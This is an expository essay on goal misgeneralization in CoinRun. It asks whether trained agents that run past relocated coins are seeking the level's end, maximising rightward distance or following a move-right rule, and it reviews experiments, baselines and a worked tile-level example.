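# Do CoinRun agents seek the end of the level or follow a rule to move right?

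## The game, the trained agent and the descriptions being compared

CoinRun is a simple platform game that researchers at the AI company OpenAI built for experiments in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A character starts at the left of each level and has to run and jump to a single coin at the right. The game generates new levels on demand, so an experimenter can train an agent (the program that controls the character) on one set of levels and test it on another. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) introduced the game for this purpose in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*.

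In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents with the coin in its usual place, at the right-hand end of the level beside a tall wall, and then tested them with the coin somewhere else. Suppose that in one test the coin lies halfway along the level. The agent clears the chasms and saws, runs past the coin and carries on to the wall, where there is nothing to collect. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent acts capably in a new setting but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

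It is harder to say what the agent does pursue. One description is that it heads for the end of the level, and another is that it has learned to move right. Both imply the same behaviour on the run just described, because the end is on the right and the wall blocks any further movement. They imply different behaviour if the end is on the left or the agent can pass through the wall, so predicting what the agent will do in such a level requires knowing which description holds.

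### Rules and levels

The character starts on the far left and the coin lies on the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character at once. A level ends when the character dies, when it collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. In the version that Langosco and colleagues used, the agent gets 10 points for collecting the coin and none for anything else, including covering distance, facing right or touching the wall.

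That version comes from Procgen, a later suite of 16 games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) released in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Procgen's CoinRun levels contain stationary saws, enemies that pace back and forth, chasms, and crates.

A number called the seed completely determines each level. In the 2019 design, the generator first picks a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The difficulty controls the number, length and height of the level's sections and how often obstacles appear. An optimal agent needs between 50 and 500 time steps to finish, depending on the difficulty. Procgen adds a separate switch between "easy" and "hard" modes, which changes the range of levels the generator draws from. Individual levels within hard mode still vary a good deal.

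Whether the agent ever has to go left in training matters to the question of direction. It can move left and jump left, but the published descriptions suggest that it seldom needs to. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning In Continuous State Spaces* (2021) says in passing that in every CoinRun level the agent "must move right and jump". *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (2018) used 1,000 episodes of expert play, and it explains one of its modelling results by saying that the experts probably moved left less often than they took other actions. The variants of the game are better evidence. When Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues wanted a game in which the agent sometimes retraces its steps, they built a separate one, CoinRun-Platforms, with coins scattered over a larger level. Procgen likewise has a memory mode for CoinRun that drops the ordinary generator's "linearity constraints".

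So an ordinary level runs in one direction, though the agent may still make small retreats. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning In Continuous State Spaces* points out that when an enemy walks towards the character, the agent must move away while there is still time. Some of those moves may well be to the left. None of these works establishes whether the generator ever produces a level that can't be finished without moving left.

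They also do not describe what stands to the left of the starting point, which is relevant to how an agent interprets a wall. If a wall closes the level on that side, the opening image of every training episode pairs a wall on the left with running right. An agent could learn from this to move away from a wall on its left.

### How the agent learns

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. PPO trains two functions together. The policy, or actor, takes the current picture of the game and assigns a probability to each possible action, and the program samples one action from those probabilities. The critic uses the same picture to estimate the reward still to come, as a single number. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by 0.999 to the power *t*, so a coin worth 10 points is worth about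 9.5 when it is 50 steps away and about 6.1 when it is 500 steps away. A slow route therefore reduces the coin's value in training, even though the game has no penalty for time.

Training alternates between playing and updating the policy and critic. After a stretch of play, the algorithm computes δ = *r* + 0.999·*V*(next picture) − *V*(current picture) for each step, where *r* is the reward at that step and *V* is the critic's estimate. A positive δ means the step turned out better than the critic had estimated. A weighted sum of δ over the current and later steps gives the advantage *A* of the action the agent took. PPO then raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. If ρ is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, PPO maximises the average of min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2)·*A*), which removes any gain from moving a probability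 more than 20% in the favoured direction in one round. The critic is also trained to make its estimates more accurate. A reward that arrives only at the end of a level therefore gradually shapes behaviour near its start. Pictures close to the coin come to have high estimates first, then the pictures that lead to those, and the policy shifts towards the actions that connect them.

Once training is over, only the policy chooses actions. The critic can still produce estimates for researchers to read, but these no longer affect the agent's behavior. This matters when the outcome to which the critic assigns high value appears to differ from the one the policy pursues.

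The policy and the critic share most of their computation because both use the output of one convolutional network, a type of network that applies the same small filters across the whole image. Each agent trained on 100,000 levels in hard mode for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor. The listed settings have 256 copies of the game running at once for 256 steps each per round, so training took about 3,050 rounds of play and adjustment, with an average of 2,000 steps on each level.

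According to the settings listed by Langosco and colleagues, the agent has no recurrent memory and no stacked frames, which matters more here than any of these numbers. A recurrent network carries some internal state from one time step to the next, so it can in principle retain information from earlier pictures. Frame stacking feeds the network the last few pictures together. Without either, the agent's network receives one picture of 64 by 64 pixels at every step, produces its probabilities, and retains nothing.

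This was an ordinary choice for the game. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues report that the Procgen games in their default form need little or no memory and that agents without memory do about as well as agents with it.

A single still picture does not show velocity, so a character on its way up can look the same as one on its way down. The original CoinRun painted two small squares in the upper left corner of the picture, one for horizontal and one for vertical velocity, and Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues found that agents learned fastest that way. The Procgen version stopped doing this, which its developers say makes the game significantly more difficult. The option still exists, but the notes that accompany the code, *Procgen Benchmark*, list it as off by default. Langosco and colleagues do not mention turning it on, so their agents most likely played without it. If they had turned it on, the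 network would also have received the character's direction and speed, but still nothing about places the character had been or seen.

### What a single picture leaves open

By default, the game centres its picture on the character, so the agent sees only a moving window of the level. An option displays the full level, but the code's notes advise against changing this setting. Near the start of a long level, the end wall is far outside the window, and it comes into view only when the character gets close. The papers give the window's size in pixels, not in level tiles, so the exact share of a run that passes before the wall appears can't be calculated from them. In a level that takes several hundred steps, it must be most of the run.

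The agent also has no memory, so its policy depends only on the current picture. If the same picture arose in two levels, one with its end far to the right and one with its end far to the left, the network would have to give the same probabilities in both. Only the first kind of level occurs in training. In all those frames without a wall, an agent that "seeks the end" can therefore do so only by relying on a fixed lesson stored in its weights, that the end is to the right. Its best action is to go right, which is also what an agent that simply "moves right" does when it receives the same picture.

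Training therefore cannot favour either one, because the two earn the same reward on every level in the training set. More training on such levels would not change that. Langosco and colleagues compare this to a known difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring from someone's behaviour what reward they are after. The same behaviour can be optimal under several different rewards, and an observer who only sees situations in which those rewards agree cannot tell which one the person is pursuing.

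A picture without the wall might still contain hints about where the end is, such as ground that tends to rise or obstacles that thin out as the end approaches. These hints could help a network estimate how far away the end is, but it could hardly learn from them that the end might lie in another direction, because in training the end is always to the right.

The lack of memory also limits how the agent can act on what it has seen. If the end wall slides out of the picture, the agent has no record that it was ever there, so it cannot decide to go back. Similarly, an agent might see that the way right is blocked and set off to the left to find a way round, but once the blockage leaves the picture, the agent no longer has that reason to go left. It can make a deliberate detour only if the detour fits inside one window or each picture along the way gives it a reason to continue. A tester who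 ignores this may count a failure caused by the network's design as evidence against the end-seeking description.

The argument depends on the architecture, so it does not apply to every CoinRun agent. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that includes a recurrent layer of 256 units. That agent could in principle remember a wall it had passed, or how long it had been running. Experiments would have to show whether it does, whereas the design of Langosco and colleagues' agents rules out such memory.

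### Three descriptions

The literature uses several phrases for what the agent learned, often as if they were interchangeable. Langosco and colleagues write that it learned to "move right", that it goes to "the end of the level", and that it navigates "as far right as possible". They list CoinRun under both directional proxies, where the agent has learned a direction instead of the true goal, and location proxies, where it has learned a place. However, they attribute the learned place only to the critic. The recordings that accompany the replication, *coinrun videos*, carry the comment that the agent "learns to go to the end of the level". These phrases cover at least three different accounts, and it helps to give each a fixed name.

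*End-seeking* is the account that the agent heads for the end of the level, wherever that is. In training, levels end at the tall wall. If the wall were on the left and the agent could see it, an end-seeking agent would go left.

*Rightward maximising* describes the agent as trying to get as far right as it can. It also has a target, but that target is distance to the right, and the wall is only an obstruction. If the only way to get further right began with a stretch to the left, the agent would go left first.

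*The rightward rule* describes the agent as pressing right by default and reacting to whatever is close by. It jumps at a chasm, waits for an enemy to turn, and perhaps steps back from one that comes too near. Under this rule, the agent isn't trying to reach any place or cover any distance. If the way right is blocked and no reaction applies, it keeps pressing right.

These descriptions are hard to tell apart in an ordinary level. A wall bounds the level, so the character's horizontal position, *x*, is as large as it can get when the character is beside the wall. Being at the end is therefore the same as having the largest possible *x*. Because the levels run one way, a rule of pressing right and dodging obstacles also gets the character there. The table gives some situations in which these no longer coincide.

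| Situation | End-seeking | Rightward maximising | Rightward rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The end wall is in view but the agent can pass through it, with open ground beyond | Stops at the wall, or turns back while it is still in view | Carries on to the right | Carries on to the right |
| The end wall is in view on the agent's left, with open ground on the right | Goes left | Goes right | Goes right |
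| The way right is blocked, and a route round the block begins to the left, all within view; the end lies beyond the block | Goes left first | Goes left first | Presses right against the block |

The words "in view" in the table matter because if the end is on the left but out of the picture, a memoryless end-seeking agent should run right like the others. It can't see anything that distinguishes this level from the 100,000 it trained on. Running right in that level would therefore not prove that an agent follows a rightward rule.

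The distinction between rightward maximising and the rightward rule is also less sharp than it looks in the table. A rule may contain any number of reactions, including one to back up a little before a high jump. With enough such reactions, a rule would produce the same behaviour as a maximiser on every level anyone might build, and it is then unclear whether the two descriptions still differ. The useful levels for telling them apart are those that require a step to the left too long, or too unlike anything in training, for a learned reaction to produce.

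The descriptions differ in the actions they predict for pictures the agent has not seen before, so experiments can test them whatever one thinks about the word "seek". If a network without memory is only a function from pictures to actions, then it has a rule by definition, and talk of seeking adds nothing to an account of its mechanism.

A test can distinguish between two descriptions only if they predict different behaviour. After observing behaviour *b*, the odds of description *D*₁ against *D*₂ are the earlier odds multiplied by *P*(*b* | *D*₁) / *P*(*b* | *D*₂). If both descriptions give the agent a 95% chance of reaching the wall, this ratio is 1 for each successful run, and a thousand such runs do not change the odds.

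An agent in an unfamiliar level may die, get stuck or wander about. These are capability failures, and they do not show whether the agent prefers a place or a direction. If an agent falls into the first chasm of an odd-looking level, we learn only that it could not cross the chasm; it may still have been seeking the end. A good test keeps everything but the critical feature close to what the agent knows, so that it can still play.

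By this standard, moving the coin is a good test of whether the agent seeks the coin. It can't distinguish the three accounts above, because an agent that fits any of them will run past the coin and end up against the wall.

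## Moving the coin away from the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues first reported moving the coin in a 2021 preprint and published the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022. In their test levels, the coin is at a random place that the character can reach, rather than at the end of the level as in training. The agent has not practised on such levels, so its behaviour there depends entirely on what it learned while the coin was at the end.

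Agents trained with different random seeds all tended to run past the coin to the end of the level. The team also tested a published agent that other researchers had trained on the original 2019 version of the game. This agent took the coin when it happened to bump into it and otherwise ran on to the end.

### How much the coin has to move in training

To see how stable this behaviour is, the team trained agents with different shares of training levels in which the coin was randomly placed. For each agent, they plotted how often it reached neither the coin nor the end (a capability failure) and how often it missed the coin but reached the end (goal misgeneralization). They measured capability failures on the training levels, where the coin is usually at the end, and goal misgeneralization on levels with random coins. The two rates describe different sets of runs, so adding them would be a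 mistake.

Misgeneralization fell steeply when 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, to about a third of its original rate in the 2021 version of the curve. Raising the percentage reduced it further.

Two per cent of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels. Suppose that an agent which ignores the coin misses it in 40% of those levels. It then loses an average of 0.02 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.08 points per episode, out of a possible 10. Even so small a loss can change the agent's behaviour, because PPO adjusts the policy picture by picture. When a coin lies just off the route, turning aside for it earns nearly 10 points more than running past it. An agent that misses the coin also stays in the level until the time limit, because touching the wall doesn't end the episode. If an ordinary run takes 200 steps, the 0.8% of episodes that last the full 1,000 steps supply almost 4% of the training data.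 Both effects follow from the rules of the game, but how much each contributed to the drop is unknown.

The replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* varied how far from the end the coin could lie during training. The experimenters chose a starting point, such as 80% of the way along the level, and placed the coin at a random 10% step between there and the end, then let it drop onto something solid. When the coin was always at the end in training, the agent again ran to the end and typically ignored a coin in the middle. When coins were spread over the rightmost 20%, it learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. That setting allows only three positions (80%, 90% and 100%), so the coin lay short of the end in about two-thirds of training levels. The results are averages over ten training runs, each tested on 1,000 episodes in unseen levels.

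In both experiments the character starts at the far left, so every coin lies to the right of the start. An agent can do well by running right until a coin comes into view and then going to it. Training with varied coin positions therefore rewards the agent for responding to coins without discouraging it from moving right by default.

Other games have needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in a maze, placing the cheese somewhere within a region at the upper right corner. As they enlarged the region, the mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

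Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how rare the informative levels can be before training stops correcting the agent. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still fall well short of the best score on the true goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, with scores on each level scaled from 0 to 1. A policy that always follows the proxy loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. So if α is at most ε, training that stops within ε of the best possible score may produce a policy that follows the proxy completely in later use. For CoinRun with 2% random coins, a policy within 0.02 of the optimum could still ignore the coin on every level. The theorem shows only that such a policy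 is possible, not that PPO tends to find it, and in CoinRun at 2% PPO mostly did not.

The same paper reports experiments in three small grid-world games, with α ranging from 0.001% to 10%. In a maze where the cheese usually lies in a corner, and in a game about collecting keys to open chests, ordinary training produced proxy-following agents until α reached about 10%. In a maze where the cheese usually lies on a dish, an α of 1% was enough to prevent proxy-following. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not run CoinRun agents themselves, but they note that the earlier CoinRun work tested no shares between zero and 2%. The CoinRun threshold could therefore be well below 2%, and the 2% figure may not apply to other games.

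They propose letting a second program choose the training levels. It favours levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the best achievable score and the agent's score. An agent that runs past coins would have high regret on levels where the coin has moved, so the program would choose more of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the optimum for this kind of training is also within ε of the best score on any later mix of the same levels. In practice, the methods they tried corrected the corner-seeking mouse at α = 1%, where ordinary training failed. Such a method still needs some levels where the coin has moved, so it can't help if the generator never moves the coin and the program can't move it by editing levels.

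### How often the agent takes the coin by accident

An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it on some runs, because the coin sometimes lies in its path. How often an agent reaches the coin therefore means little unless it is compared with how often an agent that ignores the coin would reach it. The three groups that moved the coin estimated this baseline in different ways, and their results do not fully agree.

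Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. They found that even when every training coin was at the end of the level, goal misgeneralization was less frequent than this baseline implied. The agent may have a slight tendency to go for the coin, or deaths may explain the gap. A run in which the agent dies before reaching the wall does not count as goal misgeneralization, so deaths lower that rate whether or not the coin influences the agent. The paper's description of the baseline does not make clear whether it accounts for deaths.

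The replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* has the cleanest control. The experimenters retested the agents trained with the coin at the end, this time with the coin invisible. The agents' skill at dodging obstacles was the same in both conditions, so any difference in reward should reflect a response to seeing the coin. The rewards were nearly identical. Ten agents with 1,000 episodes each give 10,000 episodes per condition, so the standard error of the difference between two success rates is at most √(2 × 0.25 / 10,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. If seeing the coin had changed the success rate by three or four points, the difference should have been visible. However, these agents had a recurrent layer and a different training algorithm from Langosco and colleagues' agents, so the result applies to the latter only by analogy.

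Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, report the most precise figure but use a less suitable control. They trained a standard agent on the original recipe, then tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline script that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got it in 55.50%, which is 3.63 percentage points lower.

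Sampling error probably does not account for the excess. The paper does not state how many levels the script played. If it also played 50,000, the standard error of the difference is about 0.31 points, and the excess is more than eleven times that. If it played only 1,000, the excess is about 2.3 times the standard error, which is weaker evidence. These figures account for random variation in the levels but not in training. A second agent trained from different starting weights might score a point or two higher or lower.

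A real difference can still arise without any attraction to the coin. To take a coin, the character must first get as far as the coin and then touch it:

*P*(takes coin) = *P*(gets as far as the coin) × *P*(touches it, having got that far).

The published scores, 59.2% for the trained agent and 55.5% for the script, are compatible with a weak attraction to the coin, with none, and even with a route that happens to miss more coins. Some invented percentages for how often each gets as far as the coin illustrate this. If the script gets that far in 75% of levels, it must touch the coin in 74% of those to score 55.5%. A trained agent that touches coins at the same rate would need to get that far in only 80% of levels to score 59.2%. That five-point improvement in survival would be unremarkable, because the trained agent can avoid monsters and the script can't. If the agent instead got that far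 in 90% of levels, its rate of touching coins would be about 66%, lower than the script's. Armstrong and colleagues consider it plausible that the agent scores higher because it has learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

They also note that their score differs a good deal from the earlier curve. They say one of the earlier paper's authors confirmed that the two papers used different baselines and considered the new scoring method reasonable. Comparing the percentages directly would therefore be misleading.

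The paper's main purpose was to demonstrate ACE, a method owned by the company Aligned AI. An agent with ACE first collected pictures from 50 levels with random coins, without receiving any reward. ACE then produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right of the level and one for getting the coin. A person chose between them, and the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen one. It took the coin in 71.70% of levels. This agent was trained to go for the coin, yet it beat the script by only 16.2 points. The standard agent's lead of 3.63 points is a little over a fifth of that. Because ACE is proprietary, the 71.70% figure is hard for outsiders to check.

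Individual runs are more informative than the totals. In one level that Armstrong and colleagues illustrate, the standard agent has passed the coin and reached the right-hand wall, where it jumps up and down indefinitely. The coin is still in view behind it, so the agent needs no memory to go back, and the ACE agent does go back in the same situation. In another level, the standard agent stops to the left of some monsters and stays there, while the ACE agent jumps straight to the coin. Armstrong and colleagues chose these examples, so we can't tell from them how common such runs are. But together with the invisible-coin control, they make it unlikely that the standard agent is meaningfully attracted to the coin, and better survival is enough to explain the excess.

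### Why the end and the direction remain tied together

The experimenters agree that the agent's target is not the coin, but in both the original paper and the replications, they do not settle on whether it is a place or a direction. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes the learned goal as reaching the end of the level. Armstrong and colleagues formally define it as a reward of 1 when the agent first gets to the right of the level, which is a place, but their caption calls it "go to the right", which is a direction.

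This loose wording does not affect the papers' main claim, which requires only that the agent capably pursues something other than the coin. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives could explain the runs, such as heading for a tall wall that faces left, and write that one plausible proxy is enough for their purposes. They then tested this alternative separately, using an end wall that the agent could walk through. More levels with relocated coins would not have helped, because the end is still the furthest point to the right in all of them.

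The jumping at the wall is weak evidence at best that the agent follows a direction. An end-seeking agent could stop once it arrived, but in training the episode ended as soon as the agent touched the coin beside the wall, so the policy had no occasion to learn what to do next. It could easily go on producing the presses and jumps that had brought it there. An agent following a rightward rule could jump because the wall resembles a crate, and a rightward maximiser could jump because getting over the wall would let it travel further right.

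Adding randomly placed coins to the training levels doesn't help either. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' terms, a level with a relocated coin distinguishes the coin from the end, but not the end from the greatest distance to the right. For the second comparison, α, the share of distinguishing levels, is zero whether the coin moves in 2% of levels or in all of them. Training on such levels can teach the agent to take coins, but it doesn't favour either account of what the agent does when no coin is in view.

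### Why the agent learned to ignore the coin

Langosco and colleagues give two general reasons why a proxy may be easier to learn than the rewarded goal. The proxy may depend on features that are simpler or easier for the network to pick up, and it may be denser, meaning that it guides the agent at more points in an episode. Moving right plausibly has both advantages. It is useful from the first step of a training level, whereas the coin appears only near the end.

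*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post based on a discussion at a summer school, turns the idea of simplicity into a geometrical argument. Among networks with three adjustable parameters, those that pursue a given goal form a surface in three-dimensional space if the goal fixes one parameter, and a line if it fixes two. Training that starts from a random point is more likely to reach a surface than a line. More generally, if a goal imposes *k* independent constraints, the share of parameter space within a small distance *d* of a solution is roughly proportional to *d* to the power *k*, so each extra constraint makes the goal much harder to reach. The post suggests that the agent learned "go to end of the level" rather than "pick up coin and go to end of level" because the simpler goal takes fewer parameters to encode.

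That comparison is unfair, because adding a requirement to a goal usually makes it more complex. A fairer comparison is with the goal "go to the coin". A network with that goal must recognise a coin, and one that goes to the end as a place must recognise the end wall. Both need the same default direction for when their target is out of view. There is no obvious reason why a wall detector should take fewer parameters than a coin detector. The rule to move right needs the default direction and the usual reactions to obstacles, but no detector for a destination.

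The post mentions the option of always moving right only in a footnote, which notes that this would earn the same reward in training but might differ from seeking the end if the agent started somewhere other than the left edge, or if the end were not at the right edge. But if the agent ignores the coin for the sake of simplicity, the same reasoning favours moving right over seeking the end. This gives some support to the rightward rule, but it depends on the assumption that training tends to produce simple solutions. The post reports no experiments. It suggests perturbing and retraining a few hundred copies of a network to see which solutions occupy more space, but its authors had no time to do so.

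A commenter on the post suspected that the order in which a network learns things matters more than how simple they are. This could happen in CoinRun. Early in training the agent acts almost at random, and the runs that happen to reach the coin contain many presses to the right. PPO makes those presses more likely. Once the agent reaches the end regularly, it touches the coin there anyway, so learning to recognise the coin would add hardly any reward. On this account, the agent doesn't learn to recognise the coin because it has already learned a sufficient behaviour, even if a coin detector would have been just as simple.

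*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides evidence on both ideas. Brown and Young used PPO to train agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Some agents had a second stage of training with a different object. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, over 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. The choices were fairly consistent. A model that gives each object a single score per agent correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs.

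Some features influenced agents much more than others. Agents tended to pursue objects that shared the shape of their training goal more than objects that shared its colour, and the cross shape had the strongest effect. Preferences from the first stage also persisted through the second. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and gave less value to the second goal's new features.

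Brown and Young describe these effects with a model in which an agent's value for an object is the sum of the values of its features. Training on a goal raises its total value to a fixed target *T*, and the model divides any shortfall among the goal's features. In the simplest case, all features are equally easy to learn and start at zero. After training on a red cross, red and cross each have value *T*/2. If the next goal is a black cross, its shape already gives it value *T*/2. The remaining *T*/2 is split equally, so cross rises to 3*T*/4 and black gets only *T*/4. Black would have got *T*/2 if the agent had trained on the black cross from the start. In the model, a feature with twice the saliency of another gains four times as much of each increase.

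In CoinRun, this could leave the coin with little influence. The coin, the end wall and movement to the right all accompany the reward in every training level. If the network learns the wall or the movement much faster than the other two, that one can account for nearly all of the reward and leave little for the coin. The order of learning would add to the effect, but perhaps not by much. Brown and Young fitted a version of their model that left out the order of the training stages, and it predicted the agents' choices almost as well as the full version. Their results thus support differences in saliency more than the commenter's emphasis on order, at least for order between separate stages of training.

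Their maze results are weak evidence about CoinRun. They used one type of network and a single training run for each sequence of goals, and they varied only features of an object's appearance, not position or direction. Their method could in principle measure the saliency of a wall or a coin, but a habit of pressing right need not depend on any object in the picture. A network can make that action more likely everywhere by changing a constant in its final layer.

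## Clearing obstacles on levels the agent has never seen

The relocated coins leave open whether the agent aims at a place, but its success on new levels seems to show that it seeks the end. A well-trained agent usually gets through a level on its first attempt, even with pits, saws and enemies in an arrangement it has never met. It jumps in different places and waits at different moments than it did on earlier levels, yet it still finishes at the end wall. On this argument, the agent must be pursuing the finish because that is the only part of the run that stays the same.

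Well-trained CoinRun agents cope with unfamiliar levels, but that alone doesn't show that they seek the end, because a four-line rule that never mentions the end can also take different routes through different levels and arrive each time. People often infer an animal's aim from this kind of flexibility. If a dog gets to its bowl through the kitchen when the kitchen door is open and through the hall when it is shut, the dog seems to be after the bowl, because no one sequence of movements would have worked both times. The same inference works in CoinRun only if an agent without the end as its aim could not cope with unfamiliar levels.

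### Scores on held-out levels

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues measured how the number of training levels affects agents' performance on levels they had not seen. Eight agents trained on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and a ninth trained on an unlimited number. Each trained for 256 million time steps, and the team repeated the experiment five times. They ran it with a small three-layer convolutional network and again with a larger one, IMPALA-CNN. The table shows the percentage of levels each agent solved after training, averaged over 10,000 episodes.

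| Training levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, held-out levels | Smaller network, held-out levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.39 | 66.58 | 66.79 |
| 500 | 99.16 | 80.25 | 70.54 |
| 2,000 | 97.82 | 90.92 | 75.60 |
| 4,000 | 97.70 | 95.87 | 78.35 |
| 16,000 | 98.04 | 97.77 | 87.58 |
| Unlimited | 98.11 | 98.29 | 90.04 |

OpenAI's announcement of the game gives an average episode length of 100 time steps, so 256 million training steps come to about 2.56 million episodes. Agents trained on 100 levels therefore had about 25,600 attempts to learn each one, but they failed a third of the time on new levels. With 16,000 training levels, agents attempted each one only about 160 times, but the larger network did almost as well on new levels as on training levels, failing about one new level in 45.

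Memorised button presses can't explain that result. The agents that ran past relocated coins had trained on 100,000 levels. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues found that about 10,000 were enough to close the gap in performance between training levels and new ones in the Procgen games, so the agents that ran past the coins can very likely clear obstacles on new levels too.

However, a held-out level comes from the same generator as the training levels, so it has new obstacles but its end is in the same place. A high score on such levels shows that the agent handles varied obstacles well, which it needs to do under all three descriptions.

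### How far an agent gets without looking

The 66.58% score of an agent with 100 training levels is weaker evidence of general learning than it may seem, because an agent can earn points in CoinRun without seeing the level. To find what score is trivially achievable, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues trained a policy on each Procgen game with its observations masked out. In CoinRun this policy earned 5 points in both easy and hard modes.

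An episode scores either 10 points or nothing, so an average of 5 means that the blind policy reached the coin in about half of its episodes. The minimum scores in the published table are all multiples of half a point, so they were probably rounded, and the true rate could be two or three percentage points higher or lower. The policy may almost always clear some levels and almost never clear others, or it may have a moderate chance on most of them. Either could produce the same average, so the average doesn't show that half of all levels need no vision.

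If the masked policy had no memory, like the paper's standard agents, it received the same blank input at every step and so chose among button presses with the same probabilities each time, presumably heavily favouring moving and jumping right. Such a policy cannot aim at the end wall or react to a saw, yet it still finishes half the levels. The script that Armstrong and colleagues used for comparison touched the coin in a similar share of levels (55.50%), but the coin was placed at random in those levels, so the script often had less distance to travel.

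Choosing among all the actions with equal probability gives a lower baseline. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) tested this random policy on easy CoinRun levels. It scored 3.28 on 100 held-out levels and 2.94 on 200 training levels, which means it completed about 33% and 29% of episodes. Each score comes from 384 episodes and has a standard error of about 0.24 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The random policy presses left as often as right. It probably reaches the coin partly because the time limit is 1,000 steps, ten times the length of OpenAI's average episode, which gives the character plenty of time to retry a jump if it stays alive.

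Both floors apply to easy mode in the Procgen version, so they can be compared directly, and the difference shows that a blind policy gains about 17 percentage points from learning which buttons to favour. Comparing them with the 2018 scores is less exact, because the 2018 game painted the character's velocity onto the picture and mixed three difficulty settings, and nobody has published a masked score for it. If the blind rate there was also about 50%, an agent trained on 100 levels had closed a third of the gap between blind play and a perfect score, and an agent trained on 16,000 had closed about 95% of it.

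Keshari also trained agents, but their scores are a poor guide to what CoinRun agents can do. The agents averaged 5.72 points on held-out levels, barely more than the masked policy. They trained on 200 levels, with 16 copies of the game in parallel and without the usual reward scaling, for 8 million steps rather than the 25 million that the Procgen developers recommend for easy mode. Keshari notes that they scored clearly lower than the developers' own easy-mode agents did after 8 million steps.

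One of Keshari's comparisons bears on the argument from different routes. The 5.72 points came from sampling each action from the policy's probabilities, which is how these agents normally play. When the program always took the most probable action instead, the same networks scored 3.57, no better than random within the margin of error. Keshari suggests that an agent that always takes the most probable action may repeat a failing manoeuvre forever, while random sampling would eventually break the pattern, though the experiments do not isolate the cause. In a weakly trained agent, then, some of the variety in routes and some of the success come from random sampling. An observer who saw such an agent fail at a ledge twice and get over it on the third try might think it had tried another approach, when the program had only drawn a different action from the same probabilities.

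The contrast between 50% and 98% can also make the difference in skill look larger than it is. Suppose every level had ten obstacles and an agent cleared each one independently with the same probability. An agent that completed half the levels would clear 93.3% of obstacles, since 0.933 to the tenth power is about 0.5, and one that completed 97.77% would clear 99.8%. Real levels differ in length and difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how a crude policy can clear most obstacles and still die in half its runs.

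### A short rule on two levels

A blind policy fails too often to explain what trained agents do, so a stronger alternative is a rule that responds to what is a short distance ahead. Suppose a level is a row of 13 tiles, numbered 0 to 12, with the coin on tile 12 and the end wall just beyond. Walking moves the character one tile to the right. A jump clears two tiles and lands on the third, even if the ground there is one tile higher. Touching a pit or a saw is fatal. The real game is more fine-grained, and these measurements are invented to keep the example easy to work through by hand.

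The rule is:

1. Look at the next tile to the right.
2. If it holds a pit, a saw or a step up, jump right.
3. Otherwise, walk right.

The two levels contain the same pieces in a different order. After a step, the ground stays at the higher level.

| Tile | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level A | start | | | pit | | | | saw | | | step | | coin |
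| Level B | start | | step | | | | pit | | saw | | | | coin |

In level A, the character walks to tile 2, where the pit is in front of it, and jumps to tile 5. It walks to tile 6 and jumps over the saw, landing on tile 9. The step is now in front of it, so it jumps again and lands on tile 12, where it takes the coin.

In level B, the character walks to tile 1 and jumps up the step to tile 4. It walks to tile 5, sees the pit and jumps, but lands on the saw at tile 8 and dies. It had cleared a pit of the same width in level A, so the rule fails here because of how the obstacles are spaced. A better player would have jumped from tile 4 and landed safely on tile 7, between the pit and the saw.

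One more line repairs this:

4. Before applying the other lines, check for a pit or saw two tiles ahead and another four tiles ahead. If both are there, jump now.

In level B, both conditions hold when the character is on tile 4. It jumps to tile 7, jumps over the saw to tile 10 and walks to the coin. In level A the new line never applies, so that run is unchanged. The four-line rule therefore jumps from tiles 2, 6 and 9 in level A and from tiles 1, 4 and 7 in level B, and it reaches the coin in both. The rule contains no destination, although someone who saw only the two runs could say that the character had found a different way to the same destination each time. The routes differ because the levels differ, and both runs end in the same place because anything that keeps moving right through a level that runs rightward reaches the wall at its end.

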